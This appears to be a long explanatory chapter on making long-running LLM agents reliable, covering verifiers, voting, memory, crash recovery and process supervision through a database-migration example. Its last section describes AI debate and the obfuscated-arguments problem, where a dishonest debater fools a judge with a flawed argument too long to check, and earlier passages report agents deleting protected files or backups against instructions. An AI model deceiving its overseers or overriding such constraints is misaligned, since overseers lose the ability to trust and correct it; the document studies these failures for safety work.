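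*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that if the critics are sound, every plan the loop returns is valid, but it returns a plan only if the model eventually proposes a valid one. The loop is useful even with models that plan well, which need fewer rounds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* also used a validation tool to judge the models' plans.

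A language model can also help write the formal description. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), models translated plans from ordinary English into a form that a verification program could check. The verdict on whether a plan was valid was correct about 96% of the time with GPT-5, compared with about 52% with GPT-4o. But some of GPT-5's translations passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan meant, so the program had correctly verified a slightly different plan.

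### Testing the real system

Once the agent has acted, a test on the real system is better evidence than any description. The agent can restore the backup on a spare machine, place a test order or compare the two databases. These tests detect faults that nobody put into a formal model, such as a full disk, but only if they cover the part of the system where the fault lies.

Checking a random sample of records can catch a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. Suppose 2% of the 200,000 customer records contain accented letters, and the copy garbled all of them. Comparing 100 random records with the originals would reveal the fault 87% of the time, and comparing 300 would reveal it 99.8% of the time. But if the copy had damaged just one record, a sample of 300 would include it only 0.15% of the time. A computer can quickly compare every field of every record, so the company has no reason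 to sample here. It would have to sample if a person had to read each item, as with translated contracts.

### Grading steps with a trained model

Some intermediate work has no exact test. No program can prove that an error log shows "nothing serious", or that an argument's fourth line follows from its third. Researchers have therefore trained models to grade such work. An *outcome reward model* gives one score to the finished answer, and a *process reward model* scores each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the step score as the estimated probability of a correct final answer, given the problem $q$ and the work so far:

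$$r_k = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_k).$$

The early work was on mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school-level word problems to compare grading only the final answer with grading each step. Both methods produced about as many right answers, and grading only the answer took less labelling. But grading the steps improved the reasoning. Among solutions with a right answer, their best system cut the share with faulty reasoning from 14% to 3.4%. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. When picking the best of 1,860 solutions to each competition problem, it chose a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader trained on outcomes.

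Human labels are expensive, so later methods generate labels automatically. Math-Shepherd, as summarised in *VeriBound* (2026), has a model finish the solution from a given step many times, then labels the step with the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic labels can still be worse than human ones, but keeping only the labels that several methods agree on improves reliability.

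*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to check the steps of a solution without step labels. The model writes out its reasoning about the solution, marks each step as right or wrong, and then judges the final answer. Training rewards only the final judgement, but the model can also get better at marking steps, presumably because finding the faulty step helps it judge the answer.

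Graders can also choose among several attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model scores candidate answers and keeps the best. This raised the success rate from 23.5% to 33% on a set of software repairs, and from 71.5% to 90% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. For agents, the same system scores several proposed actions at each step before any runs, and success rose with the number of proposals. But a grader can't help when every candidate is wrong, which may be why two-thirds of the repairs still failed.

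Another weakness of the step score for agents is that it can rate a reckless step highly, because it is defined as how likely the work is to end well. An agent that retires the old server before testing the backup will usually lose nothing, because most backups are readable. If 98% of such runs end with everything in place, the step scores 0.98, so a company that wants to forbid it needs a rule against it.

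### Asking a second model, or the same one again

A second model is easy to add as a checker, but it tends to be wrong about the same things as the first. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measured this by having models judge whether events that people had bet on had happened. Three models from different developers were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but combining the models gained about one percentage point. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.53 and 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors.

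Correlations of that size make for a weak check. Suppose two models are each wrong with probability $e = 0.18$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. When the first is wrong, the second is wrong too with probability

$$e + \rho(1-e),$$

which is between 61% and 75% here. The second model would therefore catch only about 25% to 39% of the first one's errors, compared with 82% if the errors were independent. It would also reject between 6% and 8% of good answers. With a check like that after each block, the 100-step task would succeed about half the time at best. These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the arithmetic applies to any pair whose errors overlap this much.

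A model that reviews its own work shares even more with the author. Kambhampati and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. GPT-4 was no better at verifying colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings and ended up with wrong ones. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) attributes the failure of self-review to models accepting bad solutions and rejecting good ones, which in the formula above means that $a$ is too close to $c$. Kambhampati and colleagues add that some reported successes of self-correction came from error reports that the model received from a simulator or an operating system.

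Results from GPT-4 are weak evidence about current reasoning models, which correct many of their own mistakes as they work. But even a better reviewer is limited by the information it has. If an agent read both record counts from a window connected to the old server, the counts will match however carefully it rechecks its notes. A reviewer with its own connection to both servers has to take new readings, so it can notice the mistake.

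### A million moves by voting

Voting works much better when each vote covers one small step and the errors are close to random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system in which Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and they counted a single wrong move as failure.

Each model call makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. Under this strategy, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it. Otherwise, the model makes the only legal move that uses another disk. It returns the move and the resulting position, which go into the next call's prompt. No call receives the full history, so a long transcript of earlier errors can't affect it.

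For every move, the system keeps asking until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. It also discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. At first the researchers used a program to repair badly formatted replies. When they discarded those replies instead, the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves, so the bad format was a sign of confused reasoning.

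The chance that voting picks the right move follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer can win with $k + j$ votes to $j$, and any such sequence of votes has probability $p^{k+j}(1-p)^j$. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^j(1-p)^{k+j}$. The first is always $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $j$ is. The right answer therefore wins with probability

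$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance that the whole run is free of errors.

| Accuracy of one vote | Whole puzzle at k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | almost 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 0.9978 | 0.6% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.999 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The middle row shows the accuracy the researchers measured for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning. Without voting, it would make a mistake about every 450 moves. With $k = 3$, it made none in the whole run. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so at this accuracy a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves.

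Before the full run, the researchers measured error rates on a sample of moves and estimated how much it would cost to reach a 95% chance of success with each model.

| Model | Error rate per move | Lead needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |

The nano model costs a quarter as much per token as the mini model, but using it would have cost twelve times as much overall because it needs so many votes. The researchers decided against the cheapest option, gpt-oss-20b, because the service that ran it was less reliable.

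The same formulas explain why they gave each call a single move. If a call makes $m$ moves, two votes agree only if all $m$ moves match. A call gets everything right with probability $p^m$, and the wrong answers scatter over many different sequences, so few of them match anything. The researchers' estimate of the total cost is

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)},$$

where $c$ is the cost of generating one move once and $s$ is the number of moves. Since $p$ is less than 1, dividing by $p^{m-1}$ makes the cost grow exponentially with $m$. At $p = 0.99$ and a fixed $k$, calls of 100 moves cost about 2.7 times as much as single moves, and calls of 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much. Calls of ten moves cost only 9% more, however, and the formula leaves out the expense of sending the instructions again with every call. It is a strong argument against very large pieces and a weak one for making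 every piece as small as possible.

### When the votes agree on a mistake

The researchers gave MAKER both its strategy and its division into steps. Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes it as executing a known plan. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying long numbers, a more general version also voted on how to split the problem, and it solved every five-digit case. Few real tasks come with a strategy that fits in two sentences. In many, two good answers rarely match word for word, which makes votes hard to count.

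Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If a model gets some step right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three gives the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten makes the wrong answer even more likely to win, leaving the right one with less than a 2% chance.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers have to swap sides along a single row, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The researchers gave the model the strategy and asked for one move at a time, as in MAKER. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers a side it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. It typically lost count in a long row of same-coloured checkers and returned a board one checker short. The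 method failed beyond 11 checkers a side (143 moves), although the same approach had managed over a million moves of Hanoi.

To get o4-mini to 13 checkers a side, Pushkin and Abbé had it write out the next eight moves whenever its votes on a move disagreed. It did this from the present position and again from the one before, and their system counted the votes from these longer sequences. A wrong position often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. The method used about 7 million tokens for 195 moves, almost five times as many as plain voting. With 17 checkers a side, 17 votes from GPT-5.2 agreed on a wrong answer so often that the researchers raised the number of votes to 70.

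Different models had trouble with mostly different moves, so mixing models might help more with this puzzle than it did in the prediction-market study. How much errors overlap evidently depends on the task, so a company has to measure the overlap on its own task.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model to show how much shared failures matter. Nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question. Usually each errs independently with a small probability, but with probability $q$ something misleads them all, and each then errs with a different probability. Suppose $q$ is 5%, and the error rates are 10% in normal cases and 90% in misleading ones. A single worker is then wrong 14% of the time. If nine workers with that error rate were fully independent, their majority would be wrong 0.4% of the time, but with the shared failures it is wrong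 5% of the time. Adding more workers doesn't help, because the misleading cases remain.

MAKER's errors were close to independent, though not perfectly so. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both. Each run had about 22 errors, so this rules out a large set of moves that always go wrong, but not a handful in a million. One troublesome move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt lists each peg's disks from bottom to top, but in many replies the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top one and moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was number 2. Some of these replies put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, which split the wrong votes between two answers.

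A few lines of ordinary code would have rejected that move as illegal on the first attempt. The researchers left out such a check because they wanted to test the models. In practical work, it makes sense to use an exact check where one exists and reserve voting for steps that have none.

### Where to put the checks

A check is worth running if it saves more than it costs. Let $q$ be the probability that something has gone wrong since the last check, $c$ the share of errors the check catches, $L$ the extra loss from finding the error later, and $v$ the cost of the check. The check pays when

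$$q \cdot c \cdot L > v.$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the copy damaged some records. A full comparison takes an hour and catches 95% of such faults. Repairing the damage immediately takes 2 hours, while repairing it three weeks later, after Zoë complains, takes 60. The hour spent on the comparison therefore saves $0.10 \times 0.95 \times 58$, or about 5.5 hours of repair on average. But if the agent forgot to create a table, the copy would stop within seconds with an error identifying the missing table. Finding the mistake then adds almost no work, so a separate check for missing tables isn't worth writing.

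The loss $L$ is large just before an action that nobody can undo and just after a step whose errors don't show. In the migration, these two situations account for four checks.

| When the check runs | What it does | Error that would otherwise stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| After the backup | Restores it on a spare machine and compares it with the old database | A backup that is unreadable or incomplete |
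| After the full copy | Compares every field of every record | Garbled accents, swapped columns |
| Before orders resume | Compares the last changes and sends a test order through the application and the billing program | A program that still writes to the old database |
| Before the old server goes | Restores the backup again and lists every recent connection to the old server | A damaged backup disk, a forgotten program |

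The agent does the full comparison before the company pauses orders because it might take longer than the 30 minutes the shop can stay closed. During the pause, the agent has to compare only the records that changed since the copy.

The third check is the last cheap chance to go back, because customers have not yet placed orders on the new server.

The last check deserves the most time, and the period it covers matters as much as its thoroughness. A billing program that runs on the first of each month may not connect to the old server during a week of monitoring, so the list of connections should cover at least a month and start before the switch-over.

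## Carrying state forward and recovering from failure

After each sub-task, an agent has to continue from whatever information remains from the run so far. In the migration, the agent that switches the application over may start with an empty context window, two days after another agent made the backup. It needs facts about the world, its position in the plan, and the constraints that apply throughout.

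| What has to pass on | Example from the migration | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The new tables store text in a certain encoding | The copy garbles the accents |
| Position in the plan | Batches 1 to 120 of the copy are finished | The agent copies them again |
| Standing constraints | The agent deletes no backup without approval | The agent deletes the backup to free disk space |

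Constraints are the easiest part of the state to lose. An agent that forgets how much it has copied will probably run into an error soon, but nothing in the later steps will remind it of a rule it received on the first day.

### What each kind of memory loses

The simplest place to keep all this is the context window, where the model can use it without looking anything up. But long runs can fill the window. In Luo, Zhang and colleagues' *UltraHorizon*, a benchmark in which agents have to discover hidden rules, runs average more than 200,000 tokens and 400 tool calls at the heaviest setting. When the window is full, the harness has to cut or shorten something.

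A model can also overlook text that is still in its context. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told not to modify sensitive system files. Much later, it runs a script that deletes one, although the instruction is still in the transcript.

When the context window fills up, many harnesses have the model summarise the older part of the transcript. A summary usually keeps the main events and drops exceptions, exact values and the reasons for decisions. "Backup tested, copy 60% complete" is an accurate summary of the migration, but it omits the billing program that connects on the first of each month. The agent can't notice the gap because nothing in the summary marks it. Repeated summaries make this worse. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given constraint, the constraint has only about a 60% chance of surviving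 ten summaries. The harness can avoid this by storing the constraints separately and inserting them word for word after every summary.

Written notes survive a crash and a new context window, but they record what the agent believed when it wrote them. If it wrote "copy finished" after a copy that had stopped halfway, every later agent inherits the mistake. They also omit anything that happened after the last entry.

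A database outside the model can hold exact values, and the harness can fill it directly from tool results instead of relying on the model's account. However, it stores only what its designer provided for, so it may have a field for the number of finished batches but none for why the agent chose small ones. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the model only suggest changes to such a database and that ordinary software validate each change before saving it. The framework is conceptual and has not yet been peer reviewed. Even a validated record can become wrong later, for instance if the backup disk fails overnight.

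For the migration, the harness should store the agent's position in a database and include the constraints in every prompt. The agent should recheck facts before taking any irreversible step that depends on them. Permissions should enforce the most important constraints, since a model may overlook a rule even when it is in the prompt.

### How long runs break

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON to find out where and why long runs fail. They define a task's *intrinsic horizon* as the fewest effective actions a perfect agent needs to finish it. Finding and buying headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of 8, even if a less efficient agent needs 50 actions. Intrinsic horizon depends only on the task, while horizon length and METR's time horizon measure how far a particular agent gets.

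The researchers made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks. For the web and operating-system tasks, they started only from ones that GPT-5-mini had solved without a failure. Success fell sharply as tasks grew. With two simulated robot arms, the GPT-5 model succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks, then 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three levels of length. If the second level had meant doing two of the shortest tasks, one would expect about 86%. But these agents had to write the whole plan in advance and never saw the results, so they had no chance to recover.

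Wang and colleagues sort failures into seven categories, which they illustrate with examples from several kinds of work. These are the ones for databases:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | Someone renames a column, and the agent goes on using the old name |
| Instruction | The agent guesses what "churned users" means instead of using the company's definition |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table has a "created_at" column |
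| Planning error | The agent drops the backup before the data transfer is complete |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent proposes a change to the payments tables after the user has ruled it out |
| History error accumulation | An early table includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Memory limitation | The agent retains only part of a description of hundreds of tables |

In the backup example, the migration then fails and the agent has no way to recover. An agent whose notes contain only "next: free some disk space" has no reason to hold back. It would need to know that the transfer is unfinished and that the backup has to stay until it is. (This case only illustrates the category. In HORIZON's actual database tests, the agents wrote queries and didn't migrate anything.)

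The study covers 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. Planning errors were the most common cause in every domain, from 37% of failures on operating-system tasks to 95% with the robot arms. Overall they come to about 51% if one adds up the figures by domain and 57% if one adds them up by model, so the published numbers don't quite agree. Memory limits caused 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's, while 33% of Claude's failures were in the environment category. (Some of the paper's captions name older models from the same companies.)

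Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but they don't publish each failure type's share by task length, so the trend is hard to verify. History error accumulation accounts for almost none of the failures, which is surprising in a study of long tasks. One possible explanation is that the labels record the cause at the point where the run went wrong, so an early planning error that spread would count as a planning error.

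A language model assigned the labels. On 40 failed runs, it agreed with a human expert with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts reached only 0.61 with each other. The model therefore reproduced one expert's judgements well, but other experts might have labelled many of the runs differently.

*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026) analyzes about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. It divides failures into those of planning and acting, monitoring, and evaluating the outcome, and reports that some patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. In the last two groups, the agent doesn't notice what its actions have done, which better planning wouldn't fix.

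### Carrying exact values through 196 tool calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A language model had to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint by updating four numbers over 64 rounds. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and pass the current numbers from one call to the next. A full computation takes 196 calls, and one wrong digit along the way makes the fingerprint wrong.

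The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On one provider's servers, it finished 34 runs and got 21 (62%) exactly right. By the $p^n$ formula, that corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. But another 71 runs on the same servers ended without a fingerprint. If they all count as failures, the success rate is 20% and the accuracy per call is about 99.2%. Some of them were development runs that the researchers had aborted, so the true figure is probably in between.

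Success depended on whether the harness returned the model's reasoning to it on each turn. Without this, the model usually looped or stopped within the first 24 calls. Putting the same text in the model's visible messages instead of its reasoning channel didn't help. Some providers' software rejects returned reasoning, so the same model can succeed on one service and fail on another.

Failed runs usually went wrong because the model passed on a wrong number, most often when moving the four numbers into their new positions. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and all seven failed. In another version, the researchers replaced the exact tools with model calls that voted on each result. Even correcting every arithmetic error in this version didn't rescue a run in which the main model had lost track of the numbers.

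The experiment shows that a model can carry exact values through nearly 200 dependent steps. Pai and Xian conclude that long, exact procedures don't have to be run by a hand-built program, and mention accounting as a use. Their conclusion goes too far for work that has to be right, since 13 of the 34 finished runs were wrong. An ordinary program can store four numbers without error, and Pai and Xian suggest giving the model a tool to save and reload them.

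### Noticing an error and deciding what to do

To recover from a failure, an agent first compares what it expected with what it finds. If the two differ, it can retry the action, fix whatever blocked it, make a new plan, or stop and report the problem.

All of this depends on accurate feedback. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes an agent playing a text game simulated by language models. Its task was to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table. The agent typed a command that the real game doesn't support. The real game responds to such a command with "Nothing happens," but one simulator reported that the box was on the table. The agent carried on as if this were true, and its actions failed when the researchers replayed them in the real game. A second simulator reported the failure, and the agent recovered. A migration script that prints "done" whether or not the copy worked would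 mislead an agent in the same way.

Agents often correct their own errors once they can see them. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs. Agents recovered without help from 55% of the errors in desktop tasks and 33% of those in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78. Newer models recovered more often. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%.

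Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error. They completed only 18% of those in which they recovered from some errors, about the same as the 21% for those in which they recovered from none. Recovery may not have caused the success, because easy tasks probably also have errors that are easy to fix.

After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked. Some types of error may also be so easy that an agent would recover from them every time.

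These results support waiting two or three steps before intervening, as long as the error is harmless in the meantime. If the next action can't be undone, the harness should stop the agent immediately. Duan and colleagues also trained a program to predict, from the last few steps, which errors an agent won't recover from. It identified 59% to 75% of them, depending on the model, but the researchers didn't test whether intervening at that point would have helped.

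### Finding the part of the plan that still works

The researchers who built Shakey needed a way to recover from bad sensor data and failed movements. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes their solution, a program called PLANEX that carried out the plans STRIPS had made.

For each point in a plan, PLANEX works out a *kernel*, the set of facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. It starts from the end. If the goal requires the facts $G$ and the plan has $n$ actions, then

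$$K_{n+1} = G, \qquad K_i = pre(a_i) \cup \big(K_{i+1} \setminus add(a_i)\big).$$

In words, the facts needed before an action are its own preconditions, plus everything needed afterwards that the action doesn't bring about itself.

Before each action, PLANEX tests the kernels from last to first. If $K_{n+1}$ holds, the task is finished. Otherwise, PLANEX runs the action that follows the latest kernel that holds. The robot therefore skips steps that are no longer necessary and repeats steps that failed. If no kernel holds, PLANEX calls STRIPS to find a plan that reaches one of them. Often one or two extra actions are enough to return to the original plan.

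Fikes describes an expected run in which the robot has to push three boxes together. The plan is to push box 1 to box 2, then fetch box 3 from the next room and push it to box 2 as well. The robot's map has several mistakes.

| What the robot finds | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|
| It bumps into a box that isn't on the map | Adds the box to the map and repeats the step by another route |
| Box 1 isn't where it should be, and is already next to box 2 | Skips the step of pushing them together |
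| The door to the next room is closed | Finds no kernel that holds, and gets a new plan that goes through a third room |
| Box 3 is now in the first room | Returns to the last step of the original plan |

PLANEX tests the kernels against its map, so it can't respond to a mistake in the map until the robot's sensors reveal it. Like STRIPS, it relies on complete descriptions of the actions. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson later stored plans with variables in place of particular boxes and rooms, so STRIPS could reuse all or part of an old plan as a single action.

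### Resuming after a crash

PLANEX assumes that the program carrying out the plan keeps running. An agent that works for weeks also has to survive crashes of its own software. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders factory parts. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager's approval, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery.

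Under *durable execution*, the software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning but uses the recorded results instead of repeating those steps, until it is back where it stopped. The record has to include the model's replies, because the model might choose a different supplier if asked again.

This restores the agent's memory, but the world may have changed in the meantime. The supplier may have raised the price, for example, so the agent should recheck important facts after a long wait.

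An agent can also crash after it acts but before it records the result. Suppose a supplier accepts an order for 500 parts and the agent crashes before saving the reply. When it restarts, it finds no record of the result and orders another 500. It can repeat a payment in the same way. Recording the step as finished before carrying it out doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent crashes between the two, it will never place the order.

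Some actions are *idempotent*, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. "Delete backup 17" is idempotent because backup 17 is already gone the second time, but repeating "Delete the oldest backup" deletes another backup. Naming the exact object is often enough to make a command safe to repeat.

For payments and orders, the agent can attach a unique key to each request. The receiver saves the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the saved result without processing the request again. The harness has to create and save the key before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry, because a model that invents a new key each time gets no protection. The receiver also has to support keys and remember them for long enough. If it doesn't, the agent should look for an existing order before sending another.

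### Undoing what has already happened

When a task fails for good halfway through, the agent may have to undo the finished steps. It usually can't restore the whole world to an earlier state, but it can take a *compensating action* for each step, such as a refund for a payment. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this in 1987 for long database jobs, which they called *sagas*. If a saga consists of the steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$, and $C_i$ compensates for $T_i$, the system either completes all the steps or carries out

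$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1.$$

Compensation is done in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. In the migration, emptying the new tables compensates for copying the data, and deleting the tables then compensates for creating them. After the switch-over, compensation also means returning the application to the old server and copying back the orders placed since the switch.

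A compensating action may not undo every effect. A refund returns the money, but the customer has still received a confusing email. Compensating actions can themselves fail or run twice, so they also need unique keys. Some steps, such as destroying the old server's disks, have no compensating action and should come as late as possible.

### A copy that breaks off

Suppose the harness copies the company's 200,000 customer records in 200 batches of 1,000. Each batch has its own key, which the harness saves before sending the batch. The new server saves the key and the 1,000 records in one *transaction*, so it saves either both or neither. The connection fails after the harness has received confirmations for 120 batches and sent batch 121, but before it receives a reply to that batch.

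The agent first counts the records on the new server and finds 121,000, so batch 121 must have arrived and only its confirmation got lost. Without the keys, an agent that resumed after the last confirmed batch would send those 1,000 records twice.

Next, the agent can test the plan as PLANEX would, starting from the end.

| Next step in the plan | What the rest of the plan needs | Does it hold? |
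|---|---|---|
| Switch over | The counts match | No |
| Compare the counts | The new tables hold all the records | No |
| Copy the records | The new tables exist and are empty | No |
| Create the tables | The new server runs and the agent has rights on it | Yes |

PLANEX would therefore try to create the tables again. The database would refuse because they already exist, and PLANEX would keep trying. The eight-step plan is missing the precondition that the tables do not exist yet. With that added, no row's conditions are met, and the agent needs a short new plan. It can empty the tables and start the copy again, or send the remaining batches.

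Sending the remaining batches saves time, but whether it works depends on why the connection failed.

| What the agent finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The connection works again and the disk has room | Retries batch 121 with the same key |
| The disk is full | Repairs the cause by enlarging the disk within the budget, then retries |
| The new tables reject a date format in batch 122 | Makes a new plan that converts the dates, and checks the earlier batches for the same problem |
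| An unlisted program is writing to the old database | Stops and reports to the company |

In the simplest case, the agent sends batch 121 again. The new server recognises the key, confirms the batch and adds nothing. The agent then sends batches 122 to 200, and the new server ends up with exactly 200,000 records.

If a customer in batch 121 changed her address between the two attempts, the new server still has her old address, because the key made it ignore the second copy. The agent corrects this when it pauses orders and copies the logged changes, so it must not skip that step just because the counts already match.

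## Judging a whole run: what passing every check does and does not show

Suppose the agent has moved the database, every check has passed, and it asks for approval to retire the old server. The administrator who has to decide didn't watch the run. She can probably still judge it, mainly because the work was divided into parts. It is easier for her to tell whether a backup restores than whether two days of commands were sound.

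### Supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research non-profit, made the general argument for supervising how a system works rather than its results. Developers train an *outcome-based* system on how good its final results are. A *process-based* system works through steps that people can understand, and people supervise those steps.

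Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that for some work, nobody can wait for the results. A forecast for 2050 is an example, but a person can judge today whether the forecaster used sensible data. They also argued that training on results rewards anything that makes the results look good, including deception, and that this gets more dangerous as systems become more capable. (Trained step graders bring part of the idea into ordinary training.)

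In 2023, Justin Reppert and colleagues at Ought tried the approach on questions about scientific papers. A language model answered each question through a series of small steps. When an answer was wrong, a person read through the steps, found the faulty one and rewrote its instructions. On the question of which placebo a clinical trial used, accuracy was 65%, compared with 25% for a simpler method with fewer steps. This supports the claim that people can repair a process they can read. But the researchers knew which runs to inspect because they had the right answers, whereas the administrator doesn't know whether a run contains an error.

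Reading the steps also helps only if they produced the answer. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2023 with three ways of answering a question. In the first, the model wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In the second, it wrote sub-questions and answered them all in one text. In the third, called *factored decomposition*, separate model calls answered the sub-questions without seeing the original question.

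The researchers then cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on what it wrote. They also nudged the model towards a wrong answer, for instance by giving it example questions whose right answer was always "A". Factored decomposition greatly improved faithfulness over ordinary reasoning but lost some accuracy.

Isolation helps because a call that is asked only what year someone died can't be biased toward a conclusion it wasn't shown. However, the model still has the full question when it chooses the sub-questions and combines the answers, so bias can enter at both points. For the migration, this suggests giving the comparison of the two databases to an agent that hasn't been told which result the company hopes for.

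### When every part passes and the whole is wrong

The old server ran a script that saved a backup every night. Nobody listed the script as part of the migration, because it isn't customer data and doesn't connect to the database from outside, so it was lost when the old server was shut down. The old backup restores, the records match and the error log is clean, but nobody has backed up the new server since the switch-over. Each check gave a correct result for its own part of the migration, but none covered future backups.

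Making the existing checks more accurate doesn't help much with a fault that none of them looks for. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 migrations are sound, 180 have a fault that some check looks for, and 20 have a fault that no check looks for. The checks catch 95% of the 180, so nine of those pass, and so do all 20 of the last group. Of the 829 runs that pass, 29 (3.5%) are faulty. If the same checks were perfect, those nine would fail, but 20 of the 820 runs that pass (2.4%) would still be faulty.

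A harder problem comes from research on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. To limit the judge's work, the debaters split a claim into sub-claims, and the judge examines only the one they disagree about. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described how a dishonest debater can win by making a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

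Prime numbers give a small example. If a number $N$ is prime and greater than 2, then dividing $2^{N-1}$ by $N$ leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal what divides it. A dishonest debater nevertheless claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor no larger than 89, so the debater splits the claim into four:

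| Sub-claim | True? |
|---|---|
| No number from 2 to 23 divides 8,051 | Yes |
| No number from 24 to 45 divides it | Yes |
| No number from 46 to 67 divides it | Yes |
| No number from 68 to 89 divides it | No, because 8,051 = 83 × 97 |

An honest opponent can find the 83 by trying every candidate. But if the number is suitably chosen and has 600 digits, no ordinary computer could find a divisor in a reasonable time, while the remainder test still takes only moments. The opponent then knows that one of the sub-claims is false, but not which one. If there are a million sub-claims and the judge examines one, the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

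The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument too long to examine in full. For a number that really is prime, an honest debater could make the same million sub-claims, all of them true, and the judge would see no difference between the two arguments.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called *prover-estimator debate*. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw to cast doubt on an argument. It can give each step of a 100-step argument a probability of 99%, which makes the whole argument only 37% likely if the steps are independent. To win, the prover has to show that particular estimates are too low, which it can't do reliably if it can't locate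 the flaw either.

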